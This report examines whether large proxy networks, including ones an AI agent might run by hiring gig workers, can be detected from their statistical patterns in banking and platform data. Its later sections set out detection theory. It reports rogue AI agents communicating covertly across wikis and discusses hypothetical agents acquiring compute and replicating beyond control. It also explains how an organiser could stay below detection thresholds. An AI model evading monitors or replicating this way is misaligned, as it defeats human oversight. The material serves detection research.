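# Can large networks of human proxies be detected from their overall statistical pattern?

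## How monitoring works and what a proxy network leaves behind

Banks, payment firms and online platforms run automated checks on their customers' activity, partly because the law requires many of them to look for crime and partly to limit their own losses. Most of these checks examine one customer at a time, so they could miss a proxy network. In such a network, many people, the proxies, each do something small and ordinary for an organiser, who directs and pays them but whose role stays hidden. Criminals have long run networks like this. The most familiar use money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on someone else's illicit money.

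The organiser could also be an AI system. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can hire people through gig-work platforms. One marketplace, RentAHuman, was built for this purpose, and according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), its workers have no practical way to tell whether their employer is a person or a program. There is no well-documented case yet of an AI system running a large proxy network, so most of what is known about detecting proxy networks comes from human-run operations.

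Suppose an organiser pays 1,000 people to open bank accounts, receive money and make ordinary purchases. Each proxy gets $400 a month, spends $300 of it on things the organiser wants (phones, prepaid cards, server rental) and keeps the other $100 as a wage. Individually, each proxy is a person with a new account and a modest side income. The accounts are spread across twenty banks, with fifty at each, and the network moves $4.8 million a year.

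### Who can see what

A bank can see its own customers' identity documents, income, card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers. Each bank in the example has fifty of the proxies as customers and cannot see the other 950. It can see when money arrives from an account elsewhere, but not that account's other transactions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, says in *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) that criminals deliberately spread funds over several institutions, within one country or across borders, because each institution has only a partial view.

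The operator of a payment system, the shared infrastructure that carries transfers between banks, sees payments across many banks but few details about each one. In the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, an experiment on simulated payments run with the Bank of England, the operator could use only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for sender and receiver. (Real operators often hold names and addresses as well.) Such an operator could notice payments to 1,000 accounts if they all came from one account and went through its system. It could not see cash withdrawals or payments made through other systems.

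A platform has records of its own users' sign-up details, devices, messages and orders. The gig platform where the organiser recruits may have the most revealing records, since the adverts and perhaps the instructions pass through it. But it usually has no information about what the proxies then do at their banks.

The last monitor is the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that collects reports from financial firms. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It works mainly from suspicious activity reports (SARs), confidential reports that firms file about activity they suspect. FinCEN could combine the fragments from twenty banks, but only the ones that the banks decided to report. If the banks reported one proxy in fifty, FinCEN would hold 20 reports on the network, among the 4.8 million SARs that its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*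 (2026) counts for that year.

Banks can sometimes share information about suspected laundering directly with each other. US law allows this for registered institutions, of which there are about 7,200. By FinCEN's count, about 65,500 SARs in fiscal 2025, roughly 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. The practice is newer elsewhere. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), which draws on a survey of 55 jurisdictions, found that sharing between private firms and across borders is still developing in most of them.

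### From an alert to an investigation

Monitoring at a bank starts with a rule or a statistical model. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the manual that US bank examiners use, and its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives examples of rules. One flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the level at which a bank must report cash, and another flags cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over fifteen days. Both are meant to catch structuring, the splitting of transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, which is itself an offence in the United States. More adaptive systems compare customers with their own past or with a peer group of similar customers. A proxy who receives $400 a month by transfer triggers neither cash rule and, if the peer group is made up of students and part-time workers,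 probably doesn't stand out from it either.

When activity matches a rule or a score passes a set level, the system raises an alert. At this stage the alert is only a reason to look closer, and an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one.

An analyst then reads the customer's file and account history, perhaps searches the web, and either closes the alert or recommends a report. If one of the fifty proxies at a bank trips a rule about new accounts, the analyst finds a real person with real documents and an income that looks like freelance work, which it more or less is. Closing the alert would be reasonable. Nothing the analyst sees points to the other forty-nine proxies unless the analyst checks who else the payer is paying.

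If the analyst recommends a report, a senior employee or a committee decides whether to file it, which FFIEC calls an "inherently subjective" decision. The bank does not have to identify the underlying crime, and it must not tell the customer about the report. For suspected laundering, the duty to file begins at $5,000 in total, though banks may choose to report smaller sums. One proxy in the example needs more than a year to receive that much, while the fifty at one bank together receive more than that in the first month. Whether the bank has to file can therefore depend on whether anyone there has connected the accounts. The written part of the SAR also matters, because an investigator can do little with a report on one puzzling freelancer but a good deal with one that lists fifty accounts and their common payer.

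After filing, the SAR goes into a database with other reports that firms must make, such as those on large cash transactions. Investigators and regulators searched the database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, and they seem to use it mostly to look up people they are already interested in. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had at least one such filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. Most of those filings were SARs, so about one investigation in ten started from a SAR. It is hard to know whether other agencies are similar. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports.

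These figures suggest that a SAR on a proxy in the network of 1,000 is more likely to help investigators after something else has exposed the network than to expose it. Investigators who have a name can also ask banks to search their records for it. In fiscal 2025, US authorities sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and entities to nearly 14,000 institutions, which returned 64,259 matches. These requests locate a named person's accounts and transactions across institutions, but they don't identify unnamed people who behave similarly.

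Platforms follow a similar sequence. Software scores a new account or a burst of activity on signals such as the device, the network address, the speed of sign-up and the wording of messages. A high score may trigger an automatic step, such as a demand for identity documents, or send the account to a human moderator, who clears, restricts or removes it. The process often ends there. A platform that only hosts posts or adverts generally has no equivalent of the duty to file a SAR, so the finding can stay inside the company unless staff decide to publish it or contact the police. A platform that also moves customers' money may be subject to the financial rules.

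### Four traces

Nearly everything in the chain so far is account-level detection, which judges each account or person by its own behaviour. Comparing a customer with a peer group is also account-level detection, because it still tests only that customer. Network-level detection judges a group of accounts by their links, timing or similarity. This is useful because, as *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains, a transaction can look ordinary in isolation but become informative once its place in the wider flow of funds is known. Even if every member of a network looks normal, four kinds of trace may still connect them.

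The most direct trace is a common source or destination of money. One account pays 1,000 others, which investigators call fan-out, or 1,000 accounts pay one seller, which is fan-in. Known patterns of illicit activity like these are called typologies. Looking for them does not always require elaborate software. The FFIEC tells banks to check 30, 60 or 90 days of money-order sales for recurring payees and purchasers, or for consecutive serial numbers.

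A proxy network can also leave a pattern in the timing of its activity. An organiser who pays everyone on the first of the month, or sends out one instruction at noon, produces a burst of activity in accounts with no visible reason to act together. Anyone with timestamps for enough of the accounts can test for this, including a payment-system operator that doesn't know the account holders' names.

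Proxies may also behave alike. In the example, they all opened accounts within the same few weeks, receive $400 each, and spend three-quarters of it on the same short list of goods. Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Shape of Deceit* that laundering in general is rarely anomalous and tends to follow deliberate, repeated routines. They propose searching transaction networks for known laundering patterns, and for the roles that accounts play in them, instead of for statistical outliers. On that view, the regularity that makes one proxy look normal also makes a thousand proxies recognisable. Detectors can only find a pattern this way if someone has already described it.

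The fourth trace is shared devices and contact details, such as one phone that logs in to thirty accounts, or a recovery email or delivery address that many accounts share. Checking for these works well against an organiser who operates all the accounts personally, but less well against the network in the example, because hired people use their own phones and home addresses.

All four traces have innocent explanations. A supermarket chain pays thousands of people similar amounts from one account on one day, so its payroll closely matches a proxy network if only money flow and timing are considered. Flatmates share an internet connection, and students on the same grant receive the same sum in the same week. A network-level detector has to find the group and then distinguish it from a payroll, which usually depends on who the payer is. An organiser can prepare for scrutiny of the payer too.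 Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, an account of Krook's paper, notes that a freelancer who registers a shell company passes background checks because the work is lawful.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Three quantities describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of illicit accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in fact illicit. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are illicit before anyone applies a test. To get from one to another takes a fourth number, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts that the detector flags by mistake. Then

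precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose 100 million accounts include 10,000 proxies, ten times as many as in the running example. The base rate is 0.01%. A detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate finds 5,000 of the proxies, but it also flags 1% of the other 99.99 million accounts, or about a million people. Its precision is about 0.5%, or one proxy for every 200 alerts. If each alert takes an analyst half an hour, reviewing them all would occupy around 280 analysts for a year.

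The table keeps the 100 million accounts and the 50% recall and changes the other numbers.

| Target accounts | False-alarm rate | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 500 | about 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | about 100,000 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5,000 | about 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 500,000 | 990,000 | 34% |

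The last row uses the base rate from Project Hertha's simulated data, where 1% of accounts were illicit. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision is almost 70 times higher than with 10,000 proxies, only because the targets are more common. A detector that works fairly well against financial crime in general can therefore still be close to useless against one particular network. The row with a 0.1% false-alarm rate is nearer to what banks already tolerate. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that many bank alert systems have false-positive rates as high as 95%, which means that 95% of alerts are false and precision is 5%.

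The arithmetic treats each account separately and addresses only which accounts belong to the network. Detecting that a network exists is a different and possibly easier problem. Links between accounts could also change the numbers a good deal, since an analyst who confirms one proxy can then examine everyone else the same payer funds.

### Two opposed expectations

A proxy network should become easier to detect as it grows, because each new proxy means another payment, another set of instructions and another person who might make a mistake or talk. Help Net Security presents its imagined network as a worry for fraud teams because none of the separate jobs would trigger an alert. But in the same passage, a single AI coordinator pays for everything from one wallet, so all the payments have a common source.

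An episode from 2026 gives this view some support, though it involved AI agents, not hired people. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described how outside investigators traced a swarm of OpenAI's agents across obscure wikis and text-storage sites. They matched identical strings of data posted at around the same time, similar usernames, and queries on the same odd subjects, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. Some followed network addresses to Microsoft's cloud. The investigators thus found three of the four traces without privileged access. But they had a known case to match against, a German wiki that the agents had taken over, and the activity had gone undisclosed for months. Their counts of affected sites also differed, and one investigator thought there was almost certainly more to find.

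The opposite expectation is that fragmented data and noise hide the network however large it grows. Adding proxies at new banks makes the network larger but does not let any one bank see more of it. In a small example from *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025), a method that traces links across banks correctly identified the account that controlled a laundering group but missed five other accounts, which the paper attributes to the group's structure being split between institutions. This is still a good result for an investigator, since the controlling account matters most, but a poor one for anyone who wants the full list of members. US regulators do not expect complete coverage. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every potentially illicit transaction, and FinCEN acknowledged the same in rules it proposed in April 2026, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT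 Program Requirements* reports.

Detection can also come too late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how outsiders might use public information to detect a loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent inside a laboratory obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. By the time researchers notice the unusual total, several copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

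Both sides could agree that a network of 1,000 proxies leaves traces. They disagree about whether any single observer holds enough of the data to notice them, and about how many an organiser can remove without making the network too slow or too expensive to be worth running.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, took an early pessimistic view in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It warned that authorities might be unable to find and shut down AI agents that copy themselves and pay for their own computing power once those agents had dispersed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a similar fear about copies in scattered datacentres. Both are concerned with hidden computing clusters more than with hired people, so their argument only partly applies to proxies. Unlike a server, a proxy has a legal name, had to pass an identity check to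 open the account, and can go to the police. But a cluster of specialised chips is unusual to own and draws a lot of electricity, whereas a bank with millions of customers has no particular reason to notice fifty more people with a side income.

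## Statistical theory: when many weak signals add up

Whether 1,000 people who each look almost normal can be detected depends partly on arithmetic. If every proxy differs slightly from an ordinary customer in the same direction, the differences add up as the network grows. But the random variation among everyone else also adds up, and it can hide those differences. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when the combined differences are large enough to detect, mostly while studying other problems, such as finding a few slightly unusual genes among thousands or a hidden message in a photograph.

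The simplest version of the problem ignores links between accounts, such as a common payer, which need different mathematics and are covered in the next section. Suppose a bank's software gives each account a single suspicion score, based perhaps on how new the account is and how quickly money leaves it. Ordinary customers' scores follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxies' scores follow the same curve, shifted up by an amount m. If m is 0.5, a typical proxy scores higher than 69% of ordinary customers, which would not be unusual enough to draw an analyst's attention.

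### The pooled test

Now add up the scores of n accounts. If all the customers are ordinary, the total averages zero and varies with a standard deviation of √n, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. K proxies raise the expected total by K × m. The total therefore stands

K × m ÷ √n

standard deviations above normal.

The network of 1,000 proxies with m = 0.5 raises the total score of a million accounts by 500. The standard deviation of that total is 1,000, so the increase is 0.5 standard deviations. This is too small to detect, since a population with no proxies would exceed it 31% of the time. If the same proxies, with the same scores, are all in a comparison group of 10,000 accounts, the standard deviation is only 100 and the increase is 5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an increase that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

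A better test would not make the proxies in the first case reliably detectable. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studies a problem with the same structure, in which some of an AI model's test questions have leaked into its training data. Its key quantity, the contaminated fraction times the shift times the square root of the sample size, is equivalent to the formula above. The paper describes the statistics as classical. The same type of calculation limits how well any test can perform. For 1,000 proxies in a million accounts, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to at least about 70%, compared with 100% for a coin toss.

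Cutting the comparison group by a factor of 100 improved the result tenfold. To get the same improvement from a better score, the bank would need one on which each proxy stood out by 5 standard deviations, and with such a score it could find nearly all of them individually. So narrowing the comparison group matters more than refining the score.

A real filter loses some of the proxies. One that keeps a share f of the proxies and a share g of the ordinary accounts multiplies the result by about f ÷ √g. A filter that keeps 1% of ordinary accounts therefore improves the result only if it keeps more than 10% of the proxies. Selecting accounts that were opened in the same six weeks and receive one regular transfer a month might achieve that, whereas taking a random 1% sample divides the result by ten. An analyst who doesn't know the right filter also has to try many of them, and with 10,000 comparison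 groups the highest result will usually be near 4 even if there is no network. A result of 3 would therefore not be evidence of a network, though a 5 would still stand out.

The formula also shows that a group is harder to detect when its accounts are split among banks. If the group of 10,000 is spread evenly over twenty banks, each has 500 of the accounts, including 50 proxies. Each bank's own result is then 1.1, and a result at least that high happens by chance about one time in eight. If the banks combine their totals, the result is 5 again. Each bank would need to share only one number and no customer names, but all of them would have to use the same score and the same filter.

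This result depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary accounts vary independently. In practice, a payday, a bank holiday or a popular new payment app moves many accounts together. If any two scores in the group of 10,000 have a correlation of just 0.001, far too small to notice in a pair of accounts, the standard deviation of the total rises from 100 to about 330, and the result falls from 5 to 1.5.

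### Higher criticism

Adding up all the scores works poorly when the proxies are few but stand out more. A hundred proxies who each score 3 standard deviations above normal would raise the total for a million accounts by only 0.3 of that total's standard deviation, yet some of their scores would be among the very highest. Cai and Wu (2018) note in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that most tests based on averages of the data have no power when the signal is this rare.

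A better tool for this situation is a test that the statistician John Tukey called higher criticism. He introduced it with the story of a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed testing all the results together. His test subtracts the share expected to be significant by chance from the share that was significant, then divides the difference by how much that share normally varies. A score of 2 or more would suggest that some of the effects were real, and the psychologist's score is −0.43.

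Tukey used only the 5% level. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended the idea to all levels at once. For accounts, the procedure would go like this:

1. Convert each account's score into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary account would score at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. At each p-value in the list, compare the share of accounts at or below it with the share expected by chance, and divide the difference by its normal variation.
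4. Take the largest result.

Because of the fourth step, nobody has to know in advance how many proxies there are or how much they stand out. When the shift is fairly small, the evidence is strongest at about twice the shift, rather than at the shift itself. Proxies and ordinary accounts are both rare that far out, but ordinary accounts thin out faster.

In one of the paper's simulations, which has almost the same dimensions as the running example, Donoho and Jin drew a million scores from the standard normal distribution, replaced 1,000 of them with scores shifted by 2.04, and repeated this 100 times. The pooled test would give about 2.0 here, which is suggestive at best. Counting only scores above 4.08 gives a clearer signal. About 22 ordinary accounts should score that high, and the 1,000 proxies add about 21 more, which puts the count more than 4 standard deviations above normal. *Higher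 Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports nearly the same simulation with a shift of 2, in which the results with and without the hidden scores were well separated.

A single account with a score that is extreme by chance can dominate the statistic. In simulations with 125,000 ordinary scores and no signal, the original version exceeded 31 about one time in a thousand. When p-values smaller than 1/n were left out, the level exceeded equally often fell to 5, and the paper recommends leaving them out.

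### The detection boundary

How much do rare proxies have to stand out before any test can detect them? Ingster and, independently, Jin found the answer for normally distributed scores, and Cai and Wu call it the Ingster-Donoho-Jin boundary. The theory describes rarity by a number β, defined so that the proxies' share of all accounts is n^(−β), and strength by a number r, defined so that each proxy's shift is √(2r ln n). As n grows, detection becomes certain if r is above the boundary and hopeless if it is below. The boundary is

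r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If K of n accounts are proxies and K is between the fourth root and the square root of n (about 32 to 1,000 proxies in a million accounts), the smallest detectable shift is √(ln(n/K²)). For fewer proxies, it is √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln K). With more than √n proxies, the pooled test starts to work for modest shifts.

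So no test can detect 100 proxies among a million accounts unless each stands out by about 2.1 standard deviations. The threshold rises to 3.1 for ten proxies and 5.3 for a single one. Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, even though it doesn't use K or m.

Banks usually work from the top of a ranked list of alerts. Donoho and Jin showed that when there are more than about 32 proxies in a million, looking only at the highest score requires a larger shift for detection than the best test does. The same is true of the standard method for limiting the proportion of false discoveries among flagged cases. For 100 proxies the difference is trivial (2.2 against 2.1), but for 1,000 the highest score is informative only above a shift of about 1.5, while the theoretical limit for the best test falls to zero.

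That zero can't be taken literally, because 1,000 proxies with a shift of 0.5 are plainly not detectable in a million accounts. The formula is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit as n grows, and the approach to that limit can be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin give an example on the detectable side of the boundary. At a million accounts, it corresponds to 1,000 proxies with a shift of about 1.2, and the expected value of the key count is 1.6, below the rough threshold of 2.3. At ten billion accounts, more than one for every person on Earth, the expected count reaches 2.3, but the threshold has risen to 2.5. Donoho and Jin raise the question of whether the theory describes practice in small samples, but leave it for another occasion.

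Proxies also won't all stand out by the same amount. Cai and Wu extended the theory to unequal shifts and to scores that don't follow a normal distribution. When the shifts vary in proportion to some random factor, the largest value of that factor determines the detection boundary. In the limit, a network's detectability therefore depends largely on its most conspicuous members. An organiser who keeps 95% of the proxies perfectly discreet gains less than one might expect if the other 5% are careless.

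### Knowing that a network exists and knowing who is in it

All of these tests detect whether a hidden network exists. Identifying which accounts belong to it is much harder. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) treats these as separate tasks because in many applications the signal is too weak to identify the units that carry it, even when its presence is detectable. The boundary for identifying members is r = β, or a shift of √(2 ln(n/K)). For 100 proxies among a million accounts, that shift is about 4.3, twice the shift needed to detect their presence.

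The table's numbers for this case come directly from the normal distribution rather than the asymptotic formula. A million ordinary accounts would produce about 3.4 scores above 4.5.

| Shift of each proxy | Pooled test | Accounts expected above 4.5 | Precision when half the proxies are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.6% |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 19.3 | 18% |
| 4.3 | 0.4 | 45.5 | 85% |

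At 2.1, roughly the theoretical boundary, nobody would notice anything. At 3.0 there are ten very high scores where there should be three or four, an excess that chance would produce less than once in 300 tries. At 3.5 the excess is beyond doubt. In a population of this size, presence therefore becomes detectable between 3 and 3.5, and the formula's 2.1 is too low. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review notes that the boundary is never sharp in a finite population, but that the transition zone is fairly narrow when n is reasonably large.

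Even at 3.5, flagging half of the proxies means also flagging more than four innocent customers for each proxy caught. An investigator couldn't act on the list of flagged accounts until the value reaches about 4.3.

The gap between detecting a network and identifying its members is wider still in the pooled test. In the earlier comparison group of 10,000 accounts, with 1,000 proxies and a shift of 0.5, the result of 5 leaves almost no doubt that something is wrong with the group. But if the bank flags every account that scores above 0.5, it catches 500 proxies along with about 2,800 ordinary customers, for a precision of 15%. Picking accounts from the group at random would give 10%.

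Knowing only that proxies are present could justify looking more closely at the whole group, demanding more documents, or asking other banks who is paying these customers, but it would not justify closing anyone's account.

Some of the difficulty may come from reducing each account to one number. Higher criticism requires a single p-value per account, and Kotekal warns that reducing complicated data to one summary figure can discard important information. For an account, that could include its history, device, counterparties and payment timing. The boundary for a single score applies only to detectors that use that score, and one that also uses the rest of the data may do better.

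### The square root law

A second body of theory concerns how much activity an organiser can keep hidden. It comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files. A photograph can carry a secret message in tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis is the attempt to detect such changes. In this analogy, each photograph corresponds to a proxy's account, and the hidden message to the organiser's business.

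Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, imagined a criminal who splits a secret into small pieces and hides them across many pictures on a computer. The authorities who seize the computer have an imperfect detector. If they test the pictures one at a time, they will get many positives even if the owner is innocent. Their best response is to combine the evidence from all the pictures. Ker called the criminal's method batch steganography and the authorities' method pooled steganalysis.

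The law follows from the pooled test. Suppose each proxy carries out an amount of activity a, which shifts the proxy's score in proportion, by m = c × a. Suppose also that the detector can examine the K proxies as one batch, with nobody else mixed in, so n = K. The pooled test then gives K × c × a ÷ √K, or c × a × √K. To keep the risk of detection constant as the network grows, the organiser has to reduce a in proportion to 1/√K, so the total activity, K × a, grows only with √K. With 100 times as many proxies, the organiser can do 10 times as much in total, with each proxy doing a tenth as much as before. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates the law for files, where a sender with four times as much material to hide in can hide twice as much.

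This is expensive for an organiser who pays each proxy a fixed wage. Suppose 1,000 proxies can each buy $300 of goods a month at an acceptable risk, for $100 in wages. The network buys $300,000 of goods and pays $100,000 in wages. With 100,000 proxies at the same risk, each can buy only $30 of goods, so the network buys $3 million of goods and, at the old wage, pays $10 million. Proxies might accept less money for less work, but opening an account and passing an identity check take the same effort however much they buy.

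Ker's experiments fit the law well. They used 14,000 photographs, a standard detector and tens of millions of repeated trials. Detection was poor with 10 images when the hidden data filled 1% of the available capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%, and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. The percentage multiplied by the square root of the number of images is almost the same in all three cases, as the law predicts. Beyond those points, reliability rose rapidly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapted the argument to hiding data within a single file and tested it on real steganography methods.

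Ker found that how the criminal divides the secret among the pictures makes no difference against a test that averages the detector's readings, because only the total matters. Against some other tests, Ker was surprised to find that the best plan is to fill a few pictures completely and leave the rest alone. A proxy organiser has less freedom to do this, since a person who suddenly spends thousands of dollars may trigger ordinary account-level rules.

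The condition that the detector can examine the proxies as one batch is hard to meet. The files on a seized computer form an obvious batch, but a bank's proxies are mixed in with many other customers. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) reviews research on an intermediate case, in which many people each send many files and only one or a few of those people are hiding messages. The investigator at least knows which files belong to which person. The nearest equivalent for a bank would be to group accounts by something they have in common, such as an employer or a payer, and test each group as a batch.

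If the bank can only test its whole customer base, n stays fixed as the network grows, and the pooled result depends only on the total K × m. The organiser then gains nothing by adding proxies and cutting each one's activity, but the total can be large before the test detects it. In a million accounts, 4,000 proxies with a shift of 0.5 each produce a pooled result of only 2.

### Exceptions to the law

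The square root law assumes that the hidden activity leaves some statistical trace in each file or account. If the imitation is perfect, there is no signal to add up, and the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the number of files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for imperfect systems under certain assumptions. It also argues that perfect systems will probably never exist for complicated material such as digital media, because neither side fully knows the statistics of the source. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) also presents the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

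Imitation can improve with practice, however. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a result in which the sender starts without a model of ordinary material and builds one from examples. More material gives the detector more evidence, but it can improve the sender's model enough to keep the sender ahead, so that the law no longer limits them. An organiser with thousands of proxies would be in a similar position, since every proxy is a real customer whose past statements show what ordinary behaviour looks like. A later section covers experiments on how well hidden parties adapt to a detector in practice. Imitating ordinary accounts one by one also doesn't hide the links between the proxies.

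Timing can help the organiser as well. Bash and colleagues point out that a sender can hide more if the listener doesn't know when to listen. Suppose a network is active for one week in the year, and in that week the pooled result would be 5. Over the whole year, noise from the other 51 weeks would reduce it to 0.7. Testing each week separately recovers most of the loss. The bank has to raise its threshold from about 3.1 to 4.1 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in a thousand, but a result of 5 would still exceed it.

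Real material also varies in how much it can hide. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) argues that the law cannot be used as it stands, because a smooth, uniform image is a much worse hiding place than a heavily textured one. The same presumably applies to accounts. A freelancer with irregular income and many small payments gives an organiser more cover than a pensioner whose statement looks the same each month, so the number of proxies may matter less than who they are.

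Extreme values also weaken the law. The scores from Ker's detector had heavy tails, meaning that very large errors were common enough to make the variance effectively infinite. The average score then becomes reliable more slowly than usual as files are added. With the tail Ker measured, someone using 100 times as many files could hide about 17 times as much data without an averaging test detecting it, compared with 10 times under the law. Payment amounts are also prone to extremes, but a bank can avoid most of this problem by using ranks or capping the scores.

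### When nobody knows exactly what is ordinary

The most damaging objection is that the bank may not know ordinary behaviour precisely enough. Everything so far assumes that ordinary scores average exactly zero. In a million accounts, the network of 1,000 proxies raises the average by 0.0005 standard deviations. If the bank's estimate of the ordinary average is off by that much, it cannot tell its own error from the network's effect.

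Ker ran into this problem when testing photographs for hidden data. The detector's average error on the 14,000 test images was tiny, but on some other types of image it was more than 25 times as large. Researchers had never worried about errors of that size because they hardly matter when testing one picture, but in a pooled test they produced many false positives. A constant error in the detector looks like a little hidden data in every file. Collecting more files makes the problem worse, because the false signal grows with the square root of the number of files, just as a real one would.

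Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, proved a precise version of the same point for messages hidden in a noisy channel. When everyone knows the noise level exactly, the amount the sender can hide grows with the square root of the length of the transmission. When the noise level is known only to lie within a range, the amount grows in direct proportion to the length, because the listener can't tell whether a small excess comes from a message or from a higher noise level. Che and colleagues advise taking results like the square root law "with a pinch of salt".

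For accounts, this sets a minimum size of network that the pooled test can detect. Suppose a bank knows the ordinary average only to within 0.01 standard deviations, because customers' habits drift from month to month. Then 20,000 proxies with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations can go undetected in a million accounts, and 200,000 can in ten million. In the comparison group of 10,000, the same uncertainty can hide only 200 proxies, so the network of 1,000 would still be detectable. This is another reason to prefer a narrow group, provided that the bank knows what is normal for that group as precisely as it does for its customers in general. It may well have a less precise average for newly opened accounts with irregular income.

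An obvious remedy is to estimate the ordinary pattern from the data. Donoho and Jin do this in their 2015 review, using data from cancer patients in which the scores for thousands of genes did not follow the theoretical curve. They subtracted the observed average from each score, divided by the observed standard deviation, and then applied higher criticism. The strength of the evidence still depended heavily on the choice of baseline. For the leukaemia data, a result as high as the real one would be expected by chance about once in 20,000 tries if the baseline came from simulated normal scores, but about once in 100 if it came from shuffling the patients' own data.

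Errors in the baseline can also hide real signals. *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values* (2025) simulated 5,000 tests in which many ordinary cases scored lower than the textbook curve predicts. Methods that relied on the textbook curve lost power to detect real signals, and estimating the true curve from the data restored it.

If the bank corrects for an unknown baseline by subtracting the group's own average, the pooled test always comes out at zero, whether or not the group contains proxies. The bank can still detect a minority that stands out from the rest, which is what higher criticism looks for. Ker similarly concluded that, in photographs, a test that allows for an unknown baseline can find hidden data concentrated in a few files but not hidden data spread evenly over all of them. This limitation helps an organiser only if the proxies make up most of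 the group the bank examines, or blend into it.

Another way to set a baseline is to compare each account with its own past instead of a fixed idea of normal. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) extends higher criticism to many streams of data monitored over time, of which only a few change. Comparing accounts with their own past removes lasting differences between customers, but not the effect of a change in the economy that affects everyone in the same month. It also doesn't work for a proxy with a new account, which has no past to compare.

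The alternative is to compare groups with each other. Wu describes how steganalysts began doing this after detectors trained on one source of images falsely flagged people who used another. They measured how similar each person's files were to everyone else's and looked for the outlier, which worked well against senders who used simple hiding methods. A bank could likewise check whether the people one company pays differ from those paid by similar companies. A seasonal change would then largely cancel out, because it would affect every company's group.

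## Statistical theory: when links between proxies give them away

The tests described so far reduce each account to a score and ignore its links to other accounts. To study those links, statisticians draw each account as a point and join two points if the accounts are connected, such as when one has paid the other or they share a phone number. They then test whether some part of the resulting graph has an unusual pattern of links.

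The most studied version is the planted dense subgraph problem. There are N accounts, and any two of them share a link with a low probability q, independently of other pairs. Someone may have picked K of the accounts and raised the probability to p for links within that group. The analyst sees only the links and has to decide whether this has happened. A group of proxies would be denser than its surroundings if its members passed money to each other or recruited their friends.

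### Counting links and searching for a dense group

The simplest test counts all the links and raises an alarm if there are too many. Arias-Castro and Verzelen (2013), in *Community Detection in Random Networks*, worked out when it succeeds. The proxies add about K²(p − q)/2 links, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about N√(q/2). The increase, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

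K²(p − q) ÷ (N√(2q)),

and the test works when this is large.

The alternative is a scan test. The analyst takes every possible group of K accounts, counts the links inside each one, and looks at the highest count. As N grows, this succeeds if

K × H ÷ (2 ln(N/K)) is greater than 1,

where H measures how surprising a link density of p would be if the true density were q. When links are rare, H is roughly p ln(p/q) − p + q.

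Suppose a network has a million accounts with ten links each, and 1,000 of the accounts belong to proxies. Each link joins two accounts, so there are five million links, and the standard deviation of the total is about 2,236. An increase of three standard deviations is 6,708 links. If all of these run between proxies, each proxy needs an average of 13.4 links to other proxies, which is more than the ten links an ordinary account has in total.

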